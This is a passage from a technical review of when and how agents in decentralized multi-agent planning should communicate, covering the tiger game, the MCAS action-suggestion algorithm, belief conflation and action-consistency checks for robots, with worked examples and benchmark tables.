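The tree also grows large when the agents go a long time without communicating. In the tiger game, it has $4^t$ leaves after $t$ rounds without communication. Roth addressed this with a particle filter that keeps a fixed number of sampled joint histories, and synchronised the agents' random number generators so that they draw the same samples. In the tiger game, 5,000 particles performed nearly as well as the exact tree, and 500 did clearly worse. With 500, an unlucky sample sometimes made the agents open a door after each had heard only one growl.

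Roth stored histories instead of beliefs because an agent needs to know which leaves a message contradicts, and it cannot tell from a belief of 0.5 who heard what. Lossless merging, published two years later, could remove the need to store histories in the tiger game. The agents would track only the difference between the numbers of left and right growls each has heard. After ten rounds of listening, there would be 121 possible pairs of differences instead of a million leaves, and an agent could send its own difference as its message.

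### A pool that stays small

In 2009, Wu and colleagues studied problems with more possible observations. With two agents and five possible observations each per step, ten steps without communication produce $5^{20}$ joint histories, or about 95 trillion. Their agents often went that long without communicating, and the exact version of Roth's method quickly ran out of memory.

Their agents keep a shared pool of joint histories, and the number of histories in the pool does not grow with time. At each step, every agent computes the same joint policy for the pool. It starts from random policies and improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. The joint policy tells each agent what to do after each of its own histories, so an agent can act on a private observation immediately. Its partners know the policy but not which action it chose. As in Roth's method, the agents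 have to share a random seed.

To keep the pool small, the agents merge any of an agent's histories that lead to the same next policy, keeping one at random. Wu and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if those policies are optimal for the rest of the game. Computing such policies is as hard as solving the original problem, so in practice the agents merge histories that lead to the same next action. An agent with four actions then has at most four histories in the pool, and two such agents have at most 16 pairs. If each agent has five possible observations, these grow to at most 400 pairs before the next merge.

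Merging histories by looking only one action ahead can discard too much information. In the tiger game, an agent listens again after its first growl, whichever side the growl came from, so the two histories merge and the agent forgets which side it heard. If the surviving pair of histories is "both heard left", the team's belief in the pool is 0.845, even though the truth may be the opposite.

Communication is meant to repair such errors. An agent asks to communicate when its latest observation has a probability below a small threshold under every matching history in the pool, whatever its partner observed. This suggests that the pool no longer contains the true history. The agents then exchange their observations and actions and replace the pool with the actual joint history. If the channel is down, they keep acting and exchange histories later, which Roth's agents cannot safely do.

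The test works only if a wrong pool makes some observations very unlikely. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01. In the 70% tiger game, even an agent that is certain the tiger is on the left would expect to hear it on the right 30% of the time, so no growl would trigger a message. Their test problems had more accurate sensors, which were right 90% of the time and spread their errors over several wrong readings.

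In two of these problems, they compared the pool with Roth's method using 100 particles. In box pushing, two robots can move small boxes alone or a more valuable large one together. In grid soccer, two players face one opponent on a small pitch. The scores are averages over 20 runs, and the soccer column is for the larger pitch, which has 16,131 states:

| Steps | Box pushing: pool | Box pushing: Roth's method | Soccer: pool | Soccer: Roth's method |
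|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.5 | 85.2 | 173.8 | 151.3 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 136.8 | 296.0 | 271.4 |
| 50 | 230.5 | 233.3 | 791.6 | 490.1 |
| 100 | 442.0 | 296.5 | 1,679.5 | 1,044.4 |

Roth's method scored higher in box pushing at 10 and 20 steps. It was also marginally ahead at 50, although Wu and colleagues write that the pool did better at that horizon. The pool scored clearly higher at 100 steps, and at every length in soccer on both sizes of pitch. Its agents also communicated far less often. In box pushing they did so in 10 to 13% of steps, compared with 60 to 84% for Roth's method. Messages carried no penalty in these tests, however, so agents using Roth's rule had no reason to withhold one that they expected to help even slightly.

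Neither method came near full sharing in box pushing, which earned 880.5 over 100 steps. A pool with no messages at all scored −16.

### Measuring disagreement

Adding a penalty for each message does not make the planning problem easier. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their model, in which agents can share information only some of the time, is equivalent to a Dec-POMDP with penalized messages. Recent work therefore still relies on rules of thumb for when agents should send messages, and a popular one is to send them when the agents' beliefs differ.

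*When to Communicate*, from August 2026, tests this rule on agents controlled by neural networks. Each network summarises what its agent has seen in a list of numbers, and an added layer turns the list into probabilities over eight categories. The paper calls this a belief, but nobody assigns the categories a meaning. They take whatever form helps the agent earn reward. Agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs at the previous step,

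$$D(b_i \,\|\, b_j) = \sum_k b_i(k) \log \frac{b_i(k)}{b_j(k)},$$

exceeds a fixed threshold. The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they separate.

The main comparison is with IC3Net, an earlier system that learns from reward when to open its communication gate. In the test, predators that see only neighbouring squares search a grid for stationary prey. With five predators on a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net succeeded in 88.6% of episodes, and no threshold did better than 87.4%. With ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid, the results were:

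| Method | Average steps (limit 80) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 75.31 | 31% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 75.49 | 28% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 74.21 | 35% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 73.84 | 42% |
| Threshold 1.0 | 75.60 | 35% |

Agents that always communicated and agents that never did failed every time on the large grid. So selective communication helps, but the evidence for using divergence to decide when to communicate is weak. The 42% is the best result from four thresholds, each with five training runs. The IC3Net baseline took about 75 steps. Its developers had reported 52.4, but *When to Communicate* could not reproduce that result. IC3Net also communicated less than the new gate did at any threshold, and its communication rate varied less by the paper's measure.

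On a third task, where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, the gate stayed open at every threshold. This made the thresholds equivalent, yet average reward ranged from −237.5 to −218.3 across them, with IC3Net at −230.1. Those differences must come from chance or from some other change in the set-up.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent cannot compute the divergence without its partner's belief. Using the previous step's belief avoids having to know the current one, but the partner would still have to send the earlier belief in a message. The description of the first step is also inconsistent. The paper concludes that everyone communicates at that step, but all beliefs start out identical, so the divergence is zero and the gate stays shut.

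Disagreement is an unreliable guide to when agents should communicate, even if each knows its partner's belief exactly. Suppose both tiger agents hear one growl from the left at 70% accuracy. Each believes with probability 0.7 that the tiger is there, so the divergence between their beliefs is zero. But their errors are independent, so pooling the growls would raise the belief to 0.845, enough for a team that shares everything to open the door. Roth's rule also misses this opportunity, because neither agent can tell from its own growl that speaking would change anything.

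### Estimating what the partner has

A robot can do without knowing its partner's actual belief by keeping a record of what it last told the partner. *DORA* (Diller, Cladera and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record for drones that can communicate only at close range. Each drone compares everything it has found with what it thinks a teammate knows, giving more weight to the kinds of object that the teammate is equipped to assess. When the difference passes a threshold, the drone stops exploring and flies to meet the teammate.

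In simulation, this cut the delay before a useful finding reached the right drone by up to 74.8% compared with meeting at fixed intervals. The largest cut was for two drones over a business park, where the saving was about 15% compared with a version that treated all findings as equally relevant to every drone. Over sparse farmland, counting unshared observations worked better than this method for teams of three to five drones. The only physical test used one drone, one base station and simulated detections.

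*Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) directly compares belief change with a rule closer to Roth's. Its simulated agents search a grid for survivors over a weak radio link. A coordinator combines the reports it receives and broadcasts the result, so every agent knows what information its teammates share, but not what each has yet to report. An agent sends a message only if the message's estimated value exceeds the cost of delivery.

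One way to estimate a message's value is to predict which targets teammates would choose next with and without it. Another is to measure how far the message would shift the shared belief. With the same radio budget, the belief-shift rule took 7 to 17 time slots longer than the prediction rule in eight of ten comparisons, on missions of roughly 45 to 90 slots. In the other two, where the survivors were clustered together, the difference was about two slots and within the noise.

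This favours judging a message by how it would change the team's actions, but predicting teammates' choices was hardly necessary either, since valuing a message by its length alone did about as well in nearly every comparison. Such a crude ranking was enough because a filter had already removed observations that would barely affect the team's belief.

The best moment to share also depends on the task. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) trains pairs of agents to navigate under a tight limit on messages, and finds that they do best when they send messages early, while confident, rather than waiting until they are lost. A learned rule for when to send messages did better than one based on uncertainty. But messages raised one agent's success rate only from 8.7% to 8.9%, and an agent working alone succeeded 9.2% of the time.

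*Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite for search teams. Its agents merge their maps only after the team's overall uncertainty falls below a threshold, because agents that agree too early stop exploring different places.

Sometimes agents cannot choose when to synchronise. Spacecraft operators, for example, can do so only when a ground station is in view. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (2026) searches for the contacts that operators need in order to plan as well as a single controller would. Testing each set of contacts requires solving the whole planning problem again, so the search starts with the contacts around planned engine burns and uses the full timetable only if those are not enough.

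## Using a partner's suggested action to rule out beliefs

Roth's agents tell each other what they have observed, but people who work together often just suggest an action and leave the listener to infer the reason. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) give the example of an air traffic controller who recommends a left turn to a pilot who knows there is another aircraft to the left. Turning towards traffic makes sense only if something worse lies ahead, such as high ground, so the recommendation should change what the pilot believes, whether or not the pilot follows it.

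In December 2024 Asmar and Kochenderfer extended this idea to whole teams with the Multiagent Control via Action Suggestions (MCAS) algorithm. At every step, each agent suggests a joint action. An agent that knows its partner's policy can work out which beliefs would have led to that suggestion and discard the others. This slows the exponential growth in the number of possible beliefs. The method may also suit teams that include people, since a person can suggest an action much more easily than report a probability distribution.

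### The beliefs behind an action

Before the game, the designer solves one planning problem for each agent. In agent $j$'s problem, $j$ chooses everyone's actions but receives only its own observations. The solution is a set of alpha vectors $\Gamma$, each belonging to a plan that starts with a joint action. During the game, $j$ finds the vector with the highest value at its current belief and suggests the first joint action of that vector's plan.

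A receiver can run this calculation backwards. If $\Gamma_a$ contains the vectors whose plans start with action $a$, then a suggestion of $a$ places $j$'s belief in the region

$$\mathcal{B}_a = \Big\{\, b : \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma_a} \alpha \cdot b \;\ge\; \max_{\alpha' \in \Gamma} \alpha' \cdot b \,\Big\}.$$

In the one-agent tiger game with one step left, the vector for opening the right-hand door gives a higher value than the vector for listening when the believed probability that the tiger is on the left is above 0.9. A suggestion to open that door therefore means this probability is between 0.9 and 1, and a suggestion to listen means it is between 0.1 and 0.9.

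The beliefs at which a given vector is best form a single connected region. But an action can have several vectors, and their regions may not touch. In Roth's example with two states, the first action is best when the probability of one state is below 0.25 or above 0.75. An agent whose partner suggests that action learns that the partner is fairly sure of the state, but doesn't learn which state.

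Asmar and Kochenderfer print a slightly different condition, which requires every vector in $\Gamma_a$ to be at least as good as all the others. If $\Gamma_a$ contained two vectors, this condition would keep only the beliefs at which they tie. The difference does not affect the algorithm, because the algorithm never constructs the region. It takes the finite list of beliefs the partner could hold, looks up the partner's policy at each one, and keeps the beliefs at which the policy gives the suggested action.

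### One step of the algorithm

In the basic version, one agent acts as coordinator. It has its own belief and, for each partner, a list of candidate beliefs with a count attached to each. Every step then goes as follows:

1. Each partner sends the joint action that its policy recommends at its own belief.
2. The coordinator deletes every candidate at which that partner's policy would recommend something else. If more than 200 candidates remain, it merges the closest pairs until it is down to 200.
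3. It combines its own belief with one candidate for each partner, by multiplying the probabilities for each state and rescaling them to add up to 1. It does this for every combination of candidates.
4. It picks the combined belief with the highest count, and looks up the best joint action there in the policy of a team that shares everything.
5. It broadcasts this action, and all the agents carry it out.
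6. Each agent updates its own belief with its own observation. The coordinator replaces each candidate with one new candidate for every observation the partner might have received, and merges near-duplicates.

Since everyone carries out the broadcast action, the coordinator always knows the joint action. In the earlier three-agent example, each candidate therefore has three successors instead of 12.

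The agents never add what they learn from suggestions to their own beliefs. This allows the coordinator to track those beliefs from outside. It also prevents an agent from mistaking its own observation, reflected in a partner's suggestion, for independent support.

Two beliefs count as near-duplicates if the differences between their probabilities add up to less than 0.00001. Merging them has almost no effect on value. By a standard result, the values of two beliefs differ by at most the distance between them times the largest reward or penalty, divided by one minus the discount factor. In the team tiger game, with a largest penalty of 101 and a discount of 0.9, that limit is about 0.01 points. The difference is not guaranteed to be this small when beliefs are merged to get below the cap of 200, because even the closest pair may be far apart.

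A team without a coordinator could vote or follow the agent with the shortest list of candidates, as Asmar and Kochenderfer mention. Each agent could also act on its own estimate of the joint belief, but then two agents may choose conflicting actions. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* addresses this problem.

### Two growls and three suggestions

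Take the two-agent tiger game at 85% accuracy, and suppose that each agent suggests opening a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Both agents listen twice before they send their first suggestions. The partner's belief that the tiger is on the left must then be 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03, and each of these leads to a different suggestion:

| Partner's suggestion | Partner's belief | Joint belief if coordinator is at 0.97 | If coordinator is at 0.5 | If coordinator is at 0.03 |
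|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both open right | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Both listen | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Both open left | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Suppose the coordinator has heard one growl from each side and its partner suggests opening the right-hand door. Only the candidate at 0.97 survives. Multiplying it by the coordinator's own belief gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.97}{0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.03} = 0.97.$$

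Pooling the growls themselves would give the same answer, since the two agents have together heard three from the left and one from the right. Pooling also matches every other entry in the table.

A suggestion to listen is just as informative here as a suggestion to open a door, because only a partner that has heard one growl from each side would make it. The agents also send a message at every step, so the receiver doesn't have to interpret silence, which would take heavy computation in Roth's method.

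### When several beliefs survive

Now suppose the agents exchange suggestions after each has heard only one growl. The partner's probability that the tiger is on the left is either 0.85 or 0.15. It suggests listening in both cases, so the coordinator can't rule out either belief. Suppose the coordinator heard a growl from the left. The joint belief is then 0.97 if the partner also heard left and 0.5 if it heard right. Both candidates have the same count, so the coordinator picks one at random. Half the time it picks 0.97 and has the team open the right-hand door. In about a quarter of those cases the partner heard a growl from the right, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door.

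The list can also stay much longer than two beliefs. After ten growls without any messages, the partner has 11 possible beliefs. A suggestion to open the right-hand door leaves five of them, in which the partner has heard two, four, six, eight or ten more growls from the left than from the right. If the coordinator has heard four more from the right, the best action depends on which of the five the partner holds. The team should open the left-hand door if the partner has heard two more from the left, listen if it has heard four more, and open the right-hand door if it has heard six or more.

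In these examples, the weakest part of the method is using counts to choose between the surviving beliefs. A count reflects how many paths lead to a belief, not how probable the belief is. After two growls, 0.5 has twice the count of 0.97, because the partner can hear one growl from each side in two orders. But if the coordinator has heard two growls from the left, there is a 70% chance that its partner is at 0.97 and only a 25.5% chance that it is at 0.5. The coordinator could calculate these probabilities using its own evidence about the tiger, as an I-POMDP agent does. Asmar and Kochenderfer call counting a heuristic and suggest alternatives, such as choosing the action that the team would regret least across all the surviving beliefs.

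A more specific message also shortens the list of possible beliefs. In a variant called MCAS-α, each agent names its best alpha vector instead of an action. With two steps left in the one-agent tiger game, an agent that gives the tiger a 0.85 probability of being on the left and an agent that gives it 0.15 should both listen. The first will then open the right-hand door if the next growl also comes from the left, and the second has the mirror-image plan. The two plans have different vectors, so a coordinator that knows the agent's vector also knows which side the first growl came from. However, the agents need identical lists of vectors, which rules out most human partners.

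### How well it works

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the algorithm on 20 versions of seven standard problems, with 2,000 runs of each. Most runs lasted 50 steps, with a discount of 0.9 per step. These are some of the average scores:

| Problem | Everything shared | Agents name a vector | Agents name an action | One agent decides | No coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, two agents | 59.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
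| Tiger, four agents | 153.0 | 152.8 | 152.8 | 121.3 | −121.4 |
| Meeting on a 2 × 2 grid, uniform start | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Meeting on a grid of 27 squares | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box pushing, noisy sensors | 204.3 | 203.2 | 199.8 | 178.8 | 138.5 |
| Mars rovers, uniform start | 23.9 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 |

"One agent decides" means that a single agent gives all the orders based on its own observations. Without coordination, each agent acts as if it were giving the orders, but none of them follows the others. A uniform start means that every starting state is equally likely.

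In the two-agent tiger game, the difference between MCAS and full sharing is within the margin of error. The other two scores in that row help explain why MCAS does so well. Under the team payoffs, an agent that decides for both scores about 34 if it opens a door after one growl, and about 28 if it waits until one side leads by two. The measured score of 34.3 is consistent with opening after one growl. So is the −68.1, since two uncoordinated agents that each open a door after one growl lose an average of 12.2 points each time, or about 68 over the whole game.

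The agents in this experiment were willing to open a door at a belief of 0.85, below the 0.9 in the worked example. After the first growl, each suggests opening the door on the other side, and the coordinator learns exactly what its partner heard. The coordinator is left with several candidate beliefs only in unusual cases, such as when each agent has heard two growls from opposite sides and the team then listens again. A suggestion is no shorter than a report of the growl, since there are two possible growls and three sensible suggestions, but it lets the agents coordinate without a shared language for observations.

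In the harder Mars rover problem with a uniform start, MCAS achieves only 45% of full sharing's improvement over a single decision-maker, compared with 96% in the tiger game and 82% in noisy box pushing. The loss comes from ambiguous suggestions, since the score returns to 23.9 when agents name the vector.

But the number of surviving beliefs does not explain the size of the loss. In the Mars problem, the longest list of beliefs in a run averaged two. In noisy box pushing it averaged 192, compared with about five when the agents named vectors. The average would have been higher without the cap of 200, which 87.8% of runs exceeded. Yet the box-pushing team lost only about 2% of its score. A team can evidently lose more from two beliefs that lead to different actions than from 200 that mostly lead to the same one. This supports Asmar and Kochenderfer's expectation that a better way of choosing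 among the surviving beliefs would narrow the gap.

They also had to make several of the benchmarks harder by adding noise, penalties and uncertain starting positions. In the original two-agent broadcast problem, for example, a single decision-maker and a team that shares everything both score 9.4, so suggestions can't improve the result. Adapting the benchmarks is a sensible way to find tasks in which communication matters, but it means some of the clearest gains come from problems that the method's own developers changed.

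### Why silent teams are not a fair comparison

Asmar and Kochenderfer also list the best published scores for Dec-POMDP solvers, whose agents cannot communicate. In the tiger game, the best of these scores is 13.5, while MCAS scores 58.5. Most of this gap comes from the messages MCAS agents exchange, not from a better algorithm. Al-Husseini and colleagues' exact solutions of the ten-step game show a similar gap between teams that cannot communicate and teams that share everything.

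How much communication helps also varies widely between problems. In Al-Husseini and colleagues' five-step fire-fighting problem, sharing everything raises the best possible score only from −7.07 to −6.98, while in their seven-step medical evacuation problem it raises the score from 3.27 to 6.62. In the original box-pushing problem, MCAS, which lets agents communicate without penalty, scores 223.0, slightly below the 224.4 of the best published policy without communication.

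Asmar and Kochenderfer call the comparison "informative but not equivalent". Some of the published scores may also come from slightly different problems. In a wireless networking benchmark, a team that didn't communicate reportedly scored −140.4, better than the −152.8 of Asmar and Kochenderfer's own team, which shared everything. That can't happen if both teams face the same problem and the sharing team plays optimally, so Asmar and Kochenderfer conclude that the implementations differ.

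A single agent that gives orders is a fairer baseline because, like MCAS, it sends messages at every step. It would be useful to compare MCAS with a method such as Roth's, in which agents send observations only when the benefit outweighs the penalty for sending them. The experiments include no such method and do not penalize messages.

### Counting shared evidence twice

Multiplying beliefs, as the coordinator does in step 3, is called conflation. *Conflations of Probability Distributions* (2008) proves that conflation minimises the largest possible loss of Shannon information when one distribution replaces several. The Shannon information of an event is $-\log_2$ of its probability, so rarer events carry more. *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity* (2010) gives the same result for pairs of distributions. Both results are for independent distributions, but beliefs within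 a team are often not independent.

Suppose that both tiger agents know from the start that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.9, and neither has heard anything yet. Multiplying their beliefs gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.988.$$

The team has become more confident without any new evidence. With a third agent, its confidence would be 0.9986. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider it an advantage that combining a belief with itself strengthens it. They are right when the evidence is independent, since two agents at 0.85 that heard separate growls should reach 0.97 together. But the calculation gives the same result whether the agents heard separate growls or only share the same prior.

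The correction is to divide by the belief $b_c$ that follows from the information both agents have in common. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) states this rule, which in the notation used here is

$$b(s) \propto \frac{b_i(s)\, b_j(s)}{b_c(s)}.$$

In the example, $b_c$ is 0.9, so the result is 0.9 again. In the standard tiger game, $b_c$ is 0.5 and dividing by it changes nothing, so the joint beliefs in the table of suggestions were exact.

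A uniform starting belief does not always solve the problem. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, points out that agents also acquire common information by using the same model of how the world changes. Suppose two agents with perfect hearing both learn that the tiger is on the left, and the tiger then has a 10% chance of switching sides. Each agent believes with probability 0.9 that the tiger is still on the left, and so should the team. Multiplying their beliefs gives 0.988 again. Dividing by the starting belief of 0.5 doesn't help, because the rule requires the agents' evidence to be independent given the current state, and here both agents' evidence is about where the tiger used to be.

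One of Asmar and Kochenderfer's baselines directly tests multiplication. The team multiplies the agents' true beliefs, so it doesn't need suggestions or pruning. In most problems this baseline scores about the same as full sharing. But on the 2 × 2 grid with a uniform start, it scores 5.3, the same as MCAS, while full sharing scores 5.8. The loss must come from the way the team combines beliefs. Since the starting belief is uniform, the agents' shared predictions about movement are a more likely cause than a shared prior.

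Ahmed describes a more cautious rule for cases where nobody knows what the agents have in common. The rule raises one belief to a power $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and the other to the power $1 - \omega$ before multiplying them. Two agents that share a prior of 0.9 stay at 0.9, whatever the value of $\omega$. But the rule also discounts independent evidence. Two agents at 0.85 that heard separate growls would stay at 0.85. With $\omega = 0.5$, combining beliefs with a partner that has heard nothing would lower an agent's belief from 0.97 to 0.85.

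MCAS could avoid the double counting by having the coordinator record which observations led to each candidate. The coordinator could then reconstruct the joint observation and use it to update a joint belief, as a team that shares everything does. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe this method but chose multiplication because it needs less memory and computation. With two partners and 200 candidates for each, the coordinator would have to store and update up to 40,000 joint beliefs in addition to the 400 individual ones. A two-agent team would need only one joint belief for each candidate.

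### When the partner's policy is different

The experiments gave each agent its partners' exact policies. This matters because pruning completely removes any candidate belief that does not produce the suggested action.

Suppose the coordinator thinks its partner suggests opening a door only when it is more than 0.9 confident of the tiger's location, but the partner's real threshold is 0.8. After one growl from the left, the partner believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and suggests opening the right-hand door. The coordinator's two candidates for this belief are 0.85 and 0.15. It expects the partner to suggest listening in either case, so it deletes both candidates and has none left. The published pseudocode has no rule for what to do next.

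Deleting the true belief and keeping a false one is worse than ending up with an empty list, because an empty list at least lets the coordinator detect the error. Suppose the agents send their first suggestions after three growls. The partner has heard two from the left and one from the right, so it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and it again suggests opening the right-hand door. The coordinator concludes that the partner must have heard three growls from the left, which would put its belief at 0.994. If the coordinator has itself heard two growls from the right and one from the left, it calculates a joint belief of 0.97 and has the team open the right-hand door. The coordinator expects to gain about 18 points, but the true joint belief is 0.5, so opening the door together loses 15 points on average.

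Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2022 method is more forgiving because it never treats a suggestion as impossible. It has a single agent that acts and an adviser that only makes suggestions. In one version, the agent assumes that the adviser follows the agent's own policy with probability $\tau$ and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random:

$$\Pr(\text{suggestion } a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if the policy chooses } a \text{ in state } s, \\ \dfrac{1-\tau}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

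The agent then updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as it would for any other observation. In a test where a robot had to find valuable rocks, the robot scored 10.1 alone and 16.4 with advice from an adviser that knew the true state. It needed an average of 2.8 suggestions that differed from its own choice. A robot that always followed the suggestions scored 16.9 but needed 8.4 such suggestions. A robot using the method still outscored one without advice when more than half of the suggestions were random.

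Its weakness is that it assumes the partner's suggestion depends only on the true state. In the tiger problem, a partner that knew where the tiger was would never suggest listening, so a suggestion to listen would be equally unlikely in both states and would leave the receiver's belief unchanged. With $\tau = 0.99$, a suggestion to open the right-hand door would raise the receiver's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.995, even if the partner had heard only one growl and the correct belief was 0.85. MCAS avoids this by modelling what the partner believes.

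The coordinator could combine the two approaches by keeping every candidate and reducing the weight of those that don't fit the suggestion. Suppose it has heard two growls from the left, its partner suggests listening, and it allows a 5% chance that the partner departs from the expected policy. It would then be 93% sure that the partner's belief is 0.5. If that was wrong, later suggestions could still correct it. But suggestions would never remove a candidate from the list, so merging alone would have to keep the list short.

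*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) studies a related case, in which an observer sees agents' messages and actions but doesn't know which of many optimal policies they follow. In a grid world with a hidden goal, the observer keeps every goal location for which at least one optimal policy would produce the observed actions. Applied to MCAS, this method would keep the true belief whenever the partner follows some optimal policy, but it would rule out fewer beliefs. It would not help with a partner that makes mistakes, because it assumes the agents are rational. According to the paper, checking all the optimal policies may also take too much computation if there are many.

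Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they propose studying how closely an agent's model of its partner's policy has to match the real one. The version published at AAAI in 2026 still lists this as an open problem and reports the same experiments. The results file in the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's *Supporting Code for Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* dates from October 2024. In Kochenderfer's 2026 work with Al-Husseini and Wray, agents instead share their full histories whenever a link is available, so that work does not test what happens when an agent misinterprets a suggestion.

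A second open problem named in the 2026 version is that agents may not follow the coordinator's instructions. If a partner opens a door when told to listen, the tiger moves, but the coordinator still relies on the earlier growls and extends its list of candidates from beliefs that are no longer correct. Planning is also harder for large teams. A team of $n$ agents needs $n + 1$ policies, one for each agent's suggestions and one for the joint belief, and each policy becomes exponentially harder to compute as the number of agents grows. Once the policies were ready, all the simulations ran on a laptop.

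## Robots that must agree on an action while holding different observations

Without a coordinator to give orders, robots that have observed different things may choose different joint actions, and each then carries out only its own part of the one it chose. Kundu, Rafaeli and Indelman (2024), in *Multi-Robot Communication-Aware Cooperative Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs*, give the example of two robots heading for the same spot. They crash because they have chosen different joint actions, though either action would have avoided a collision if both robots had followed it.

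Robots can also agree on the wrong action. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, by Moshe Rafaeli Shimron and Vadim Indelman, describes two robots that want to learn which cells of a grid are on fire. Each has looked at its own cell, found it almost certainly empty and not told the other. Each is therefore still unsure about its partner's cell, and both decide that they should swap places. If they had pooled their observations, they would have known that both cells were probably empty and gone to look at a third.

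Robots are action consistent if they all select the same joint action. They are optimally action consistent if that joint action is also the best one given everything the team has observed. Neither property requires the robots to have equal beliefs. "Best" here means the best fixed sequence of actions, which can't change in response to new observations. It is therefore a lower standard than the best policy of a team that shares everything.

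### Checking that the partner will choose the same action

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman also simulate the task on a 2 × 2 grid. Both robots start in the top left cell, and each can move right or down to observe the cell there. Their sensors are correct 75% of the time. Each robot already has one reading of the right-hand cell that it has not shared. The team's reward rises as its uncertainty about the fires falls.

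Suppose the prior probability of a fire is 0.5 in the right-hand cell and 0.85 in the lower one. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty each plan removes on average. A cell with a 0.5 probability of fire has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a cell the robots are sure about has none.

| Plan | Given one robot's own reading | If the two readings agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go right | 0.258 | 0.132 | 0.332 |
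| One goes each way | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.287 |
| Both go down | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

A robot that knows only its own reading prefers that both robots go right, whether it read "fire" or "empty". But if the two readings agree, the robots together already know a good deal about the right-hand cell, and both should go down.

Kundu and colleagues designed a check, VerifyAC, that lets a robot confirm that its partner will choose as it does:

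1. The robot finds the best joint action for its own belief.
2. For every sequence of observations that its partner may have received since they last shared data, it works out the partner's belief and the joint action the partner would choose.
3. It does the same for every sequence that it might itself have received, because its partner has to consider all of these.

If the same joint action is best in every case, the robots can act without communicating. Otherwise, they send each other observations and repeat the check until it succeeds. In the worst case, they share all their observations. The method is for two robots that know each other's actions and sensor models. These robots can use private observations to choose a joint action, whereas Roth's agents act only on what the whole team knows.

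In the example, the check succeeds at once because each robot would choose for both to go right, whichever reading it gets. The robots then agree without a message, but there is a 62.5% chance that their readings match, in which case they have chosen the worst of the three plans. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee the shared action is best given each robot's own belief, but not given the pooled data.

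### Fewer messages, more computation

The number of observation sequences to check grows exponentially with the time since the robots last shared data. A relaxed version of the method adds up the probabilities of the sequences that favour each action. In both the second and third steps, it accepts an action whose total is the highest or exceeds a threshold $1 - \epsilon$. A faster variant stops examining sequences once one action is certain to have the highest total.

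Kundu and colleagues tested these methods on two simulated robots searching a disaster area for 200 steps. These are the averages when every cell starts with a 0.5 probability of holding a victim:

| Method | One-way messages | Steps with different choices | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 400 | 0 | 1.2 s |
| Share nothing | 0 | 179 | 1.3 s |
| Agreement guaranteed | 238 | 0 | 17.8 s |
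| Relaxed, $\epsilon = 0.9$ | 175 | 0 | 408.6 s |
| Relaxed and faster, $\epsilon = 0.9$ | 182 | 0 | 147.2 s |

Across three kinds of starting belief, the version that guarantees agreement sent 37.5% to 40.5% fewer messages than full sharing. The paper's text reports a reduction of 40–60%, but its message counts support only about 40%. The relaxed versions sent even fewer messages, and the robots chose different actions in no more than about two of 200 steps. But robots that communicate less often have more possible histories to check, so the running time rises steeply. The guarantee also requires messages to get through. When the simulation blocked communication in 30 of the 200 steps, robots using the version with the guarantee chose different actions in about 16 steps.

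The relaxed method's probabilities also leave out information that each robot has. The method calculates how likely each of the partner's observations is from the shared history alone, so that both robots get the same figures. In the tiger game at 85% accuracy, a robot that has heard one growl from the left would calculate a 50% chance that its partner also heard one from the left. The correct probability, given what the robot itself heard, is 74.5%.

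Results were weaker in a test with camera data from real robots, in which two robots had to map a room and track their own positions. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, they exchanged 82% as much visual data as robots that shared everything, yet chose different plans in about 24% of planning sessions, compared with 38% for robots that shared nothing. The method achieved 54% of full sharing's improvement in score over no sharing from one robot's viewpoint, and 34% from the other's.

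### Planning for data the robots have not pooled

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman have the robots try to agree instead on the joint action that would be best given their pooled data. Each robot has only its own part of that data and looks for this action in two layers.

In the first layer, robot $i$ lists the observations $h_j$ that its partner $j$ may have kept to itself. For each possibility, it combines $h_j$ with its own history $h_i$ and finds the best joint action $a^*(h_i, h_j)$. The probability that action $a$ is best for the pooled data is then

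$$\Pr(a \text{ is best} \mid h_i) = \sum_{h_j} \Pr(h_j \mid h_i)\, \mathbf{1}\big[a^*(h_i, h_j) = a\big].$$

The robot selects the action with the highest probability, provided that the probability is above a threshold $1 - \epsilon$. Otherwise it communicates.

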